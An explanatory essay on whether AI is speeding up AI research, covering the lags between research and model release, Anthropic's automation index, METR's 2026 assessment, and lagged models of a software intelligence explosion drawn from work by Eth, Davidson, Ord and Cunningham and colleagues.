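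Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but it still finished training one new model in August or September and another in September or October. Pausing one part of the work can delay the result by less than the length of the pause if other steps continue.

Hardware shortages lengthen any step that needs chips. Experiments may have to wait for chips that a large training run is using, or the training run may have to wait for chips that are running existing models for customers. New data centres can relieve the shortage, but only after the time it takes to build them.

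### Why release dates do not give the cycle time

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about three months apart on average. 9to5Mac and Reuters reported that it released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only three weeks apart in September 2026. Three weeks is hardly enough time to pretrain a large model, let alone use it to design the next one.

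Releases can come this close together because rounds overlap. If a company's rounds take nine months and a new one starts every three months, three are in progress at any time. When researchers start using a new model, the next two are already under way, so it can influence only their later stages. The first model to benefit fully comes out nine months later.

A company can also release several models from one pretraining run, or hold back a finished one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes four unreleased Anthropic models that a list of release dates would miss. Three finished training between July and October 2026, and the other is from 2022.

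Mistaking the release interval for the cycle time can greatly exaggerate growth. If each nine-month round multiplies research output by 1.5, output doubles every 15 months. Someone who assumed a round took three months, because releases came three months apart, would calculate a doubling time of five months.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. Its scale runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic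 measured.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic took its ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for producing such figures and may rely on AI systems to judge work that AI has done.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast research goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, if people spend a long time supervising it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if that were right for half of the work, and the other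 half did not speed up, research as a whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

Claude's share of the work also rose in less time than the nine months a round takes, so a large model released in August would have gained little in pretraining from the level of automation that Anthropic measured that month.

### When a speed-up should become visible

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests of AI into one scale. According to an Epoch analysis from September 2026, the highest score had risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, 17 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier, which is close to the trend.

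AI may not yet have sped up AI research, or it may have done so without the effect having reached released models. Which is right depends on how long the effect takes to reach them. Suppose research became faster on 1 May 2026, midway between Anthropic's two readings, and that the index normally rises 15 points a year. Suppose also that a departure from this trend is convincing once it reaches five points, or four months of ordinary progress. The table shows when the departure would reach that size.

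| Delay between research and release | First models to benefit | Convincing date if research is twice as fast | Convincing date if it is 1.4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, as for some post-training | June 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
| 5 months, as for pretraining and testing | October 2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
| 12 months, as for a new chip design | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
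| 24 months, as for a new fab | May 2028 | September 2028 | March 2029 |

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that a runaway loop was not close. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, one of his reasons was that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. In this example, the absence of a visible speed-up would be evidence against a much larger one that worked mainly through quick changes to post-training, but it would provide almost no evidence about pretraining, because the first models to benefit would not appear until October.

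Someone who thinks that the effect is only delayed should therefore say when the speed-up began, how large it is and how long it takes to reach a released model. For example, an index still on trend in spring 2027 would be strong evidence against the claim that software research doubled in speed in May 2026 and that the effect takes five months to reach released models.

In practice the dates would be less sharp. Claude's role grew over several months, so its effect would probably build up gradually too. Software improvements also have a wide range of lags, and those with the shortest lags should show first. A long pretraining lag would not explain many months without any gains from post-training. The index tracks the best released model from any company, so a faster pace at one company might not show until that company took the lead.

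### A yardstick that ran out

Another common measure is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. OpenAI's o1, the leading model in December 2024, had a horizon of 41 minutes, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 53 minutes about a year later. *AI 157: Burn the Boats* gives 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, but warns that the results are noisy. The horizon rose from 41 minutes to 6.5 hours in 14 months, doubling every 4.3 months on average.

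METR changed its set of tasks during that period, so this estimate is approximate, but other estimates are similar. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later found 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, in which models must succeed 80 percent of the time. The four-month doubling time in the regulator example is therefore reasonable for this measure.

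It may not be reasonable for others. An AI agent with a 1 percent chance of ruining a task at each step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. If the failure rate falls to 0.5 percent, that length doubles to 138 steps, although the agent may be no better at having ideas. Ord points out that the time horizon, like the mean time between failures, could become infinite while a model still lacked creativity or the ability to learn efficiently.

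In 2026, models' time horizons also reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not measure longer horizons reliably. At one doubling every four months, the horizon grows from 12 hours to 16 in under two months. The measure therefore became much less useful for detecting acceleration as Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it.

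### Looking inside a developer

Scores for unreleased models avoid one part of the delay, the time between training and release. METR's researchers studied such scores at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, along with data on computing and staff. They published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration,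 mostly by helping human researchers rather than by working alone.

Including unreleased models changed the estimate. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. Adding the internal models makes that reading much harder to defend. A visibility delay would produce this difference, though a handful of unusually good models could look the same for a while.

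The estimated speed-up of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the tests give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

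METR's finding and the steady Epoch index can both be right. The finding covers a single company's models, including unreleased ones, while the index tracks the best released model from any company. The table also suggests that a 1.4-fold speed-up across the industry would be hard to see in the index within a few months.

The November result of 1.9 is just below a doubling, and METR had data on newer models, so the result conflicts less than it seems to with Anthropic's September finding that its progress had not shown a sustained doubling. In a separate review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,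 research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration at the time.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

The delays that hide a recent speed-up also make an early one harder to attribute to AI. If pretraining and testing take five months, a model released in October 2025 reflects pretraining research done by about May. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, matheus popst doubts that AI sped up any researcher at an AI company before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, which came out in September 2025. If that is right, AI's help with pretraining research would first appear in models released around February 2026. Any speed-up seen in earlier models would have to come from AI's help with post-training, which has a shorter lag, or from another cause.

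METR's account, in which other factors played a larger role in late 2025 and AI played a growing role afterwards, fits this timing fairly well. The research Claude led cannot explain the start of the acceleration, because Claude still led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research in February. Its work as an assistant might explain more.

popst applies the same argument to the Epoch index, whose growth nearly doubled in 2024, at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers much. He suggests that companies may be scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, which would speed up progress only temporarily. METR's finding about training compute does not necessarily rule this out, because a company can move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. If he is right, progress should slow as those methods take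 up a large share of the budget, even while AI does more of the research.

METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He defended the redactions, saying that the details could help other companies go faster, and said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

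Companies could make the delay easier to measure without revealing their methods. Ord suggests requiring them to report their current cycle times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If they also reported when large runs start and finish and when staff first use each model, outsiders could work out which models might have benefited from a given level of automation. Outsiders would still need scores for unreleased models, because a company that kept its best models to itself could speed up for a long time without any change in the public index.

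## What lags do to forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often use models with no lag. In these models, an improvement to AI software speeds up research at once, whereas a real developer would first spend months on experiments, training runs and tests. Leaving out the lag doesn't change whether a model predicts acceleration, but it can make the predicted acceleration far too fast.

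### The model without a lag

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe a standard version of the forecast in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI does all AI research while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed, so progress can come only from better software. If progress keeps accelerating, they call it a software intelligence explosion.

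In the simplest example, the hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doubling times are 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, which add up to eight months. If every doubling takes three times as many papers, the times lengthen from 2 months to 3 and then 4.5, so progress slows and no explosion occurs.

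Economists write the same idea as an equation. Let x be the efficiency of the software and C the computing power that runs AI researchers, so the amount of AI labour is C·x. A model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995 then gives

x′ = δ·(C·x)^λ·x^(1 − β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above 0, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If C is fixed, the equation becomes the power law x′ = a·xᵖ, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β.

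For simplicity, we set λ to 1 and write q for 1/β. q is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The returns exponent p is 2 − 1/q, so an explosion requires q above 1.

Eth and Davidson collect estimates of q from several fields. For image recognition, Epoch AI found a median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures use the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort, and they come from years when computing power was also growing quickly. Eth and Davidson adjust for gains that the data miss, and then for the difficulty of making progress on fixed hardware. They arrive at a range of about 0.5 to 2, which leaves open whether q is above 1.

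In his Forethought paper, Toby Ord points out that x measures efficiency, not intelligence, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### The same model with a three-month lag

Suppose each software improvement takes three months to reach the AI systems that do the research. The difficulty of the next discovery still depends on what researchers know now, but the amount of AI labour depends on software from three months ago. With time in months, the equation is

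x′(t) = a·x(t − 3)·x(t)^(1 − 1/q)

The table compares the lagged model with the lag-free model for two values of q that Eth and Davidson use as examples. In the lag-free model, the first doubling takes one month. The lagged model has the same gain rate and starts after three months of constant AI labour.

| Months since full automation | q = 0.7, no lag | q = 0.7, three-month lag | q = 3, no lag | q = 3, three-month lag |
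|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3 | 2.8 | infinite | 3.8 |
| 6 | 14 | 5.5 | infinite | 21 |
| 9 | 27 | 9.6 | infinite | 490 |
| 12 | 46 | 16 | infinite | 460,000 |

When q is 3, the lag-free model reaches infinity after 81 days. The lagged model has grown less than fourfold by then, because no improved AI is doing research yet. It still grows super-exponentially, increasing nearly a thousandfold in the fourth quarter.

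The threshold for acceleration is q = 1 in both models. In the lagged model, the number of digits in x grows in the long run by a factor of about q over each lag, so growth is super-exponential whenever q is above 1, however long the lag. But x never reaches infinity in finite time, because with a fixed lag only the immediate part of the feedback could make it do so, and the exponent of that part, 1 − 1/q, is always below 1.

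The lag also matters when progress fizzles out. Eth and Davidson point out that with q at 0.7, software would still improve roughly 30-fold in about ten months once AI could do all AI research. With the lag, it would improve about 11-fold over the same period, which is still rapid.

A lag that stays at three months is a strong assumption, however. Developers would have every reason to shorten it.

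### Davidson's retraining study

Tom Davidson examines how much training could slow an explosion in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He measures acceleration by N, the number of times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles, so a smaller N means faster acceleration. His best guess for N is about 5, though he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. In the power law, N equals 1/(p − 1), so N = 5 corresponds to p = 1.2.

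He begins with a simple theoretical argument. In each round of progress, researchers improve the software and then train a new model. For a round to take half as long, both steps must take half as long. The first five doublings of efficiency make software research twice as fast. A sixth doubling can halve the training time, if the developer uses it to train an equally capable model with half the computing power instead of a larger one. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five.

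Adding 1 to N to account for training has a small effect on the timing. If the first doubling takes a month, the doubling times add up to 7.7 months when N is 5 and 9.2 months when N is 6, about 20 percent longer. The effect is proportionally larger in a more explosive case, where raising N from 1 to 2 lengthens the total from 2 months to 3.4. But the addition never brings p down to 1, so in this argument training delays an explosion without preventing it.

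Davidson also built two spreadsheet models. Both start just after a developer has trained an AI that can do all AI research, when software is improving about ten times as fast as it was in 2025. In one, every new algorithm improves the AI immediately. In the other, half the computing power searches for better algorithms while the other half keeps training the AI with the best ones found so far. The initial doubling time in the table assumes the amount of AI labour stays fixed. All times are in months.

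| N | Initial doubling time | Time to infinity without retraining | With retraining, after a 100-day initial run | With retraining, after a 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the initial training run lasted 100 days and at least twice as long if it lasted 30. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs have already become much shorter or improvements that need no retraining are large. He presents the work as a rough research note and says he is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

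The spreadsheets show a much larger delay than the theoretical argument because they start with AI research already ten times as fast while training still takes 100 days. In the theoretical argument, training gets faster along with everything else, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to about ten days by that point.

Solving the spreadsheet's equations for N = 3 supports this explanation. The time to infinity is 15 months after a 100-day run, 9 months after a 30-day run and 5.3 months after a 10-day run, compared with 4 months without retraining. With the 10-day run, retraining adds about a third to the time, while the theoretical argument predicts an increase of about 30 percent when N rises from 3 to 4.

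The better estimate therefore depends on whether automation arrives suddenly or gradually. Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads suggest that automation is arriving in stages, though over months rather than years. Developers might have time to shorten their training runs, but perhaps not by a factor of ten.

### Why the retraining model still reaches infinity

Three equations describe the spreadsheet model for N = 3 and a 100-day initial run. Let w be the total research done so far, x the efficiency of the training software and z the capability of the AI, all starting at 1. With time in days,

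w′ = z/60, x = w^1.5 and z′ = x/200

A more capable AI does more research each day, which makes training more efficient, so the AI improves faster. In Davidson's results, z reaches 1.6 after 60 days, 2.5 after 100 and 13 after 200. His commentary gives a 100-fold increase by day 200, but the equations match the lower figure.

The model has a lag, because a better algorithm does little for an AI that has already trained for 100 days. But it has no minimum lag. As soon as researchers find a better algorithm, the training already under way becomes slightly more productive, and the AI becomes slightly better at research a moment later. When improvements come fast enough, these small immediate effects are enough to drive growth to infinity. The exponentially distributed lag in the earlier section on singular growth has the same property.

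Real developers can't always improve a model in this way. A change to the model's basic design, for example, can require training a new model from scratch. Davidson mentions that the researcher Ege Erdil made a version of the spreadsheet with retraining from scratch. To see how much the assumption matters in a simple case, suppose a new run starts every 100 days with the best algorithms then available, lasts 100 days and uses half the computing power, as before. The company switches to each new model if it is better than the old one.

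| Day | Capability with continuous retraining | Capability with 100-day runs from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 200 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 300 | 160 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 31,000 | 11 |
| 454 | infinite | 11 |
| 800 | | 2,000 |

Growth from scratch is still super-exponential, because the gain from each run rises from about twofold at first to fivefold by day 800. But it is far slower, and capability never becomes infinite.

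Most real training probably lies between these two cases. Developers often improve a finished model through post-training, which resembles the continuous case, while large changes to pretraining resemble the from-scratch case. The company in the example would also do better with shorter runs once its algorithms were improving quickly.

Even a short minimum lag would eventually slow growth in the continuous model. By about day 400, capability doubles every week. If no improvement could affect research in less than a week, growth would fall well behind the original curve from around then. The lag would make little difference to the first thousandfold improvement, which might matter most to anyone trying to prepare.

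### Ord's floor and the phases of an explosion

Ord's objection rests on his view that every kind of loop has a minimum cycle time. In his Forethought paper, AI shortens the cycles towards that minimum. If each cycle improves AI by a constant factor, growth passes through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the research and cycles get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
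3. Cycle times approach their minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. AI nears some ceiling and progress levels off.

The result depends on the gain per cycle. If each cycle adds a fixed amount, the third phase is linear. If the gain per cycle keeps rising, growth can remain super-exponential even after cycles stop getting shorter.

In the next example, each cycle multiplies capability by 1.5. The first cycle takes nine months, and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the one before. The table shows when capability passes various levels, both if cycles can keep shrinking and if no cycle can take less than a month.

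| Capability, relative to the start | Month reached with no minimum | Month reached with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 82 | 82 |
| 1 million | 88 | 94 |
| 1 billion | 90 | 111 |
| 1 trillion | 90 | 128 |

Without a minimum cycle time, capability becomes infinite at month 90, whereas with one it ends up growing 130-fold a year. The two versions are the same for more than six years, so no one could tell them apart using evidence from that period. The minimum makes no practical difference if the ceiling on capability is 10,000 times the starting level, but if the ceiling is a billion times the starting level, capability reaches it nearly two years later.

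Eth and Davidson had already considered in their Forethought report whether training time would prevent an explosion. They argue that the length of a training run is partly a business decision. A developer weighs the benefit of finishing early against the cost of computing power, and fast progress would favour shorter runs because a model would soon be out of date. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could cut its runs to a third of their length and still train with ten times as much effective compute. They conclude that runs could eventually approach zero length, so training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

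They also list ways to improve an AI without a long training run, such as better prompts, short periods of extra training and better software around the model. Ord expects the quickest of these loops to run out of improvements soon. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks forecasters often make the mistake of imagining that AI research is just programming.

A little evidence supports Ord's view of the quickest loops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human researchers continued to benefit from spending more. This was one task, with a curve based on a single run, and newer agents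 might get further before they stop.

The two sides disagree less than the word "infinity" suggests, since neither expects a literal infinity. Ord doesn't estimate how short cycles could become. Minimums of three months and one hour would both rule out infinity, but they lead to very different forecasts. For most practical purposes, the minimum cycle length and how much AI could improve before reaching it matter more than whether growth could become infinite.

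Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that using AI to do AI research probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't think this makes it safe. If AI progress became ten times as fast without accelerating further, society would face a decade of change every year. A rival three months behind the leader would be as far behind as one trailing by 30 months today. There would also be less time to learn from the problems of one generation of models before the next arrived.

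A minimum cycle time makes even a constant tenfold speed-up harder to reach. Suppose a nine-month round includes three months of training that nobody can shorten. If everything else became instantaneous, progress would be only three times as fast. For progress to be ten times as fast, each three-month round would have to multiply capability by about 3.9, compared with 1.5 for the original nine-month round. A developer might achieve this if its AI researchers also found many more improvements in each round.

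### A forecast based on today's data

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate without growth in computing power or human staff. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in a finite time. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and acceleration requires the product to exceed 1:

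- The return to research is the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. This is the quantity q. Both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that making software twice as efficient adds about 4.5 points.
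- The response of research to capability is the increase in research effort from each extra point on the index. They have almost no direct evidence for this.

With the first two estimates, the loop accelerates if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, so the product of the three quantities is only about 0.6.

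Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger. The loop could be weaker or stronger than they estimate. They think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, and engineers' productivity is only part of what determines the pace of research. But the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, taken at face value, would be enough if the company's best internal model scored less than 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

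None of the equations includes a lag. Adding one would not change the 15 percent threshold, for the same reason that a three-month lag left the threshold for q unchanged, so the conclusion about self-sustaining acceleration would stand. But with any minimum lag, meeting the condition would not lead to an intelligence explosion in the sense Cunningham and colleagues use.

A lag could also bias the first of the three estimates. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives the correct return if both grow steadily, however long the lag, but not after a sudden rise in effort. Suppose both triple each year, then effort starts growing tenfold each year, with results that take six months to appear. Efficiency keeps growing at its old rate for those six months, so the measured return falls from 1 to 0.48 although the true return hasn't changed.

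This may soon matter in practice. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for its own coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues use older figures for efficiency and research effort, partly because they don't know how much of the total budget goes to this use. They leave measurement during unsteady growth for later work.

Ignoring lags has its largest effect when loops run at different speeds. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a general condition for when several loops can jointly cause acceleration, even if none could do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues use it to add a second loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. The condition adds up the strengths of the loops but ignores how long they take.

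Suppose a software loop that takes three months contributes 0.6 to the returns exponent, and an economic loop that takes three years contributes 0.5. The total is 1.1, so growth is super-exponential, but in the long run the number of digits in capability would double only about every ten years. It would double every 1.8 years if both loops took three months. Cunningham and colleagues leave economic loops out of their calculation partly because they expect them to be slower. A forecast that included these loops would need estimates of their lags as well as their strengths.

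### What measurements can settle

Measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will reach infinity (see the earlier section on singular growth), so Ord treats a returns exponent above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues give an example of how a loop that looks explosive can stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI improved that process until it needed no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Researchers who measured the improving process might see it accelerate without limit while overall progress stopped.

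Few decisions depend on Ord's point about infinity, though he is right. Someone planning safety tests for next year, for example, needs to know how much AI might improve in that time. Measurements of current returns and lags can help estimate this, provided neither changes too much during the year.

Ord also warns that growth is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, while measurements of AI are rough. A lag reduces this problem in the short run. The next table uses this section's earlier equation with a three-month lag and sets q just below and just above 1. In the lag-free model, the first doubling again takes one month.

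| | Growth over a year, q = 0.9 | Growth over a year, q = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No lag | 430-fold | 2-million-fold |
| Three-month lag | 30-fold | 59-fold |

A small error in q makes a one-year forecast nearly useless if there is no lag. With the lag, only a few rounds of feedback fit into the year, so the two forecasts differ only by a factor of two. The gap would grow much larger in later years, or if the lag became shorter. A forecaster who knows the lag can therefore do much better than one who knows only the returns.

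This strengthens Ord's case for requiring developers to report their cycle times. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like from AI companies, including spending on staff and computing power, the growth of software efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces, but they don't include cycle times. The two proposals would work well together because a forecast needs both returns and lags.

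A cycle time can mislead if it is reported without the capability gain per cycle. Suppose a developer cuts its rounds from nine months to six. If each round still multiplies capability by 1.5, progress is 1.5 times as fast. But if the developer has just started to release smaller improvements, each round might multiply capability by only 1.31, and the pace of progress hasn't changed. Companies might also define a cycle differently, or choose to report their quickest or slowest loops depending on whether they want to look fast or safe.

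Reports would also not show how short cycles could eventually become. A developer may have spent years doing three-month training runs without ever having a strong reason to shorten them. A steady fall in cycle times would be more informative, especially if the gain from each cycle did not fall too.

Some safeguards don't require anyone to predict how an explosion would end. Eth and Davidson suggest in their Forethought report that companies commit to a limit on the pace of software progress, for example five times its recent rate, and exceed it only with specific protections. Such a limit would apply to singular growth, a fast exponential and a temporary spurt. But a company would have to measure the pace inside its own research. If it measured only released models, it could already be training faster successors by the time it found that it had passed the limit.
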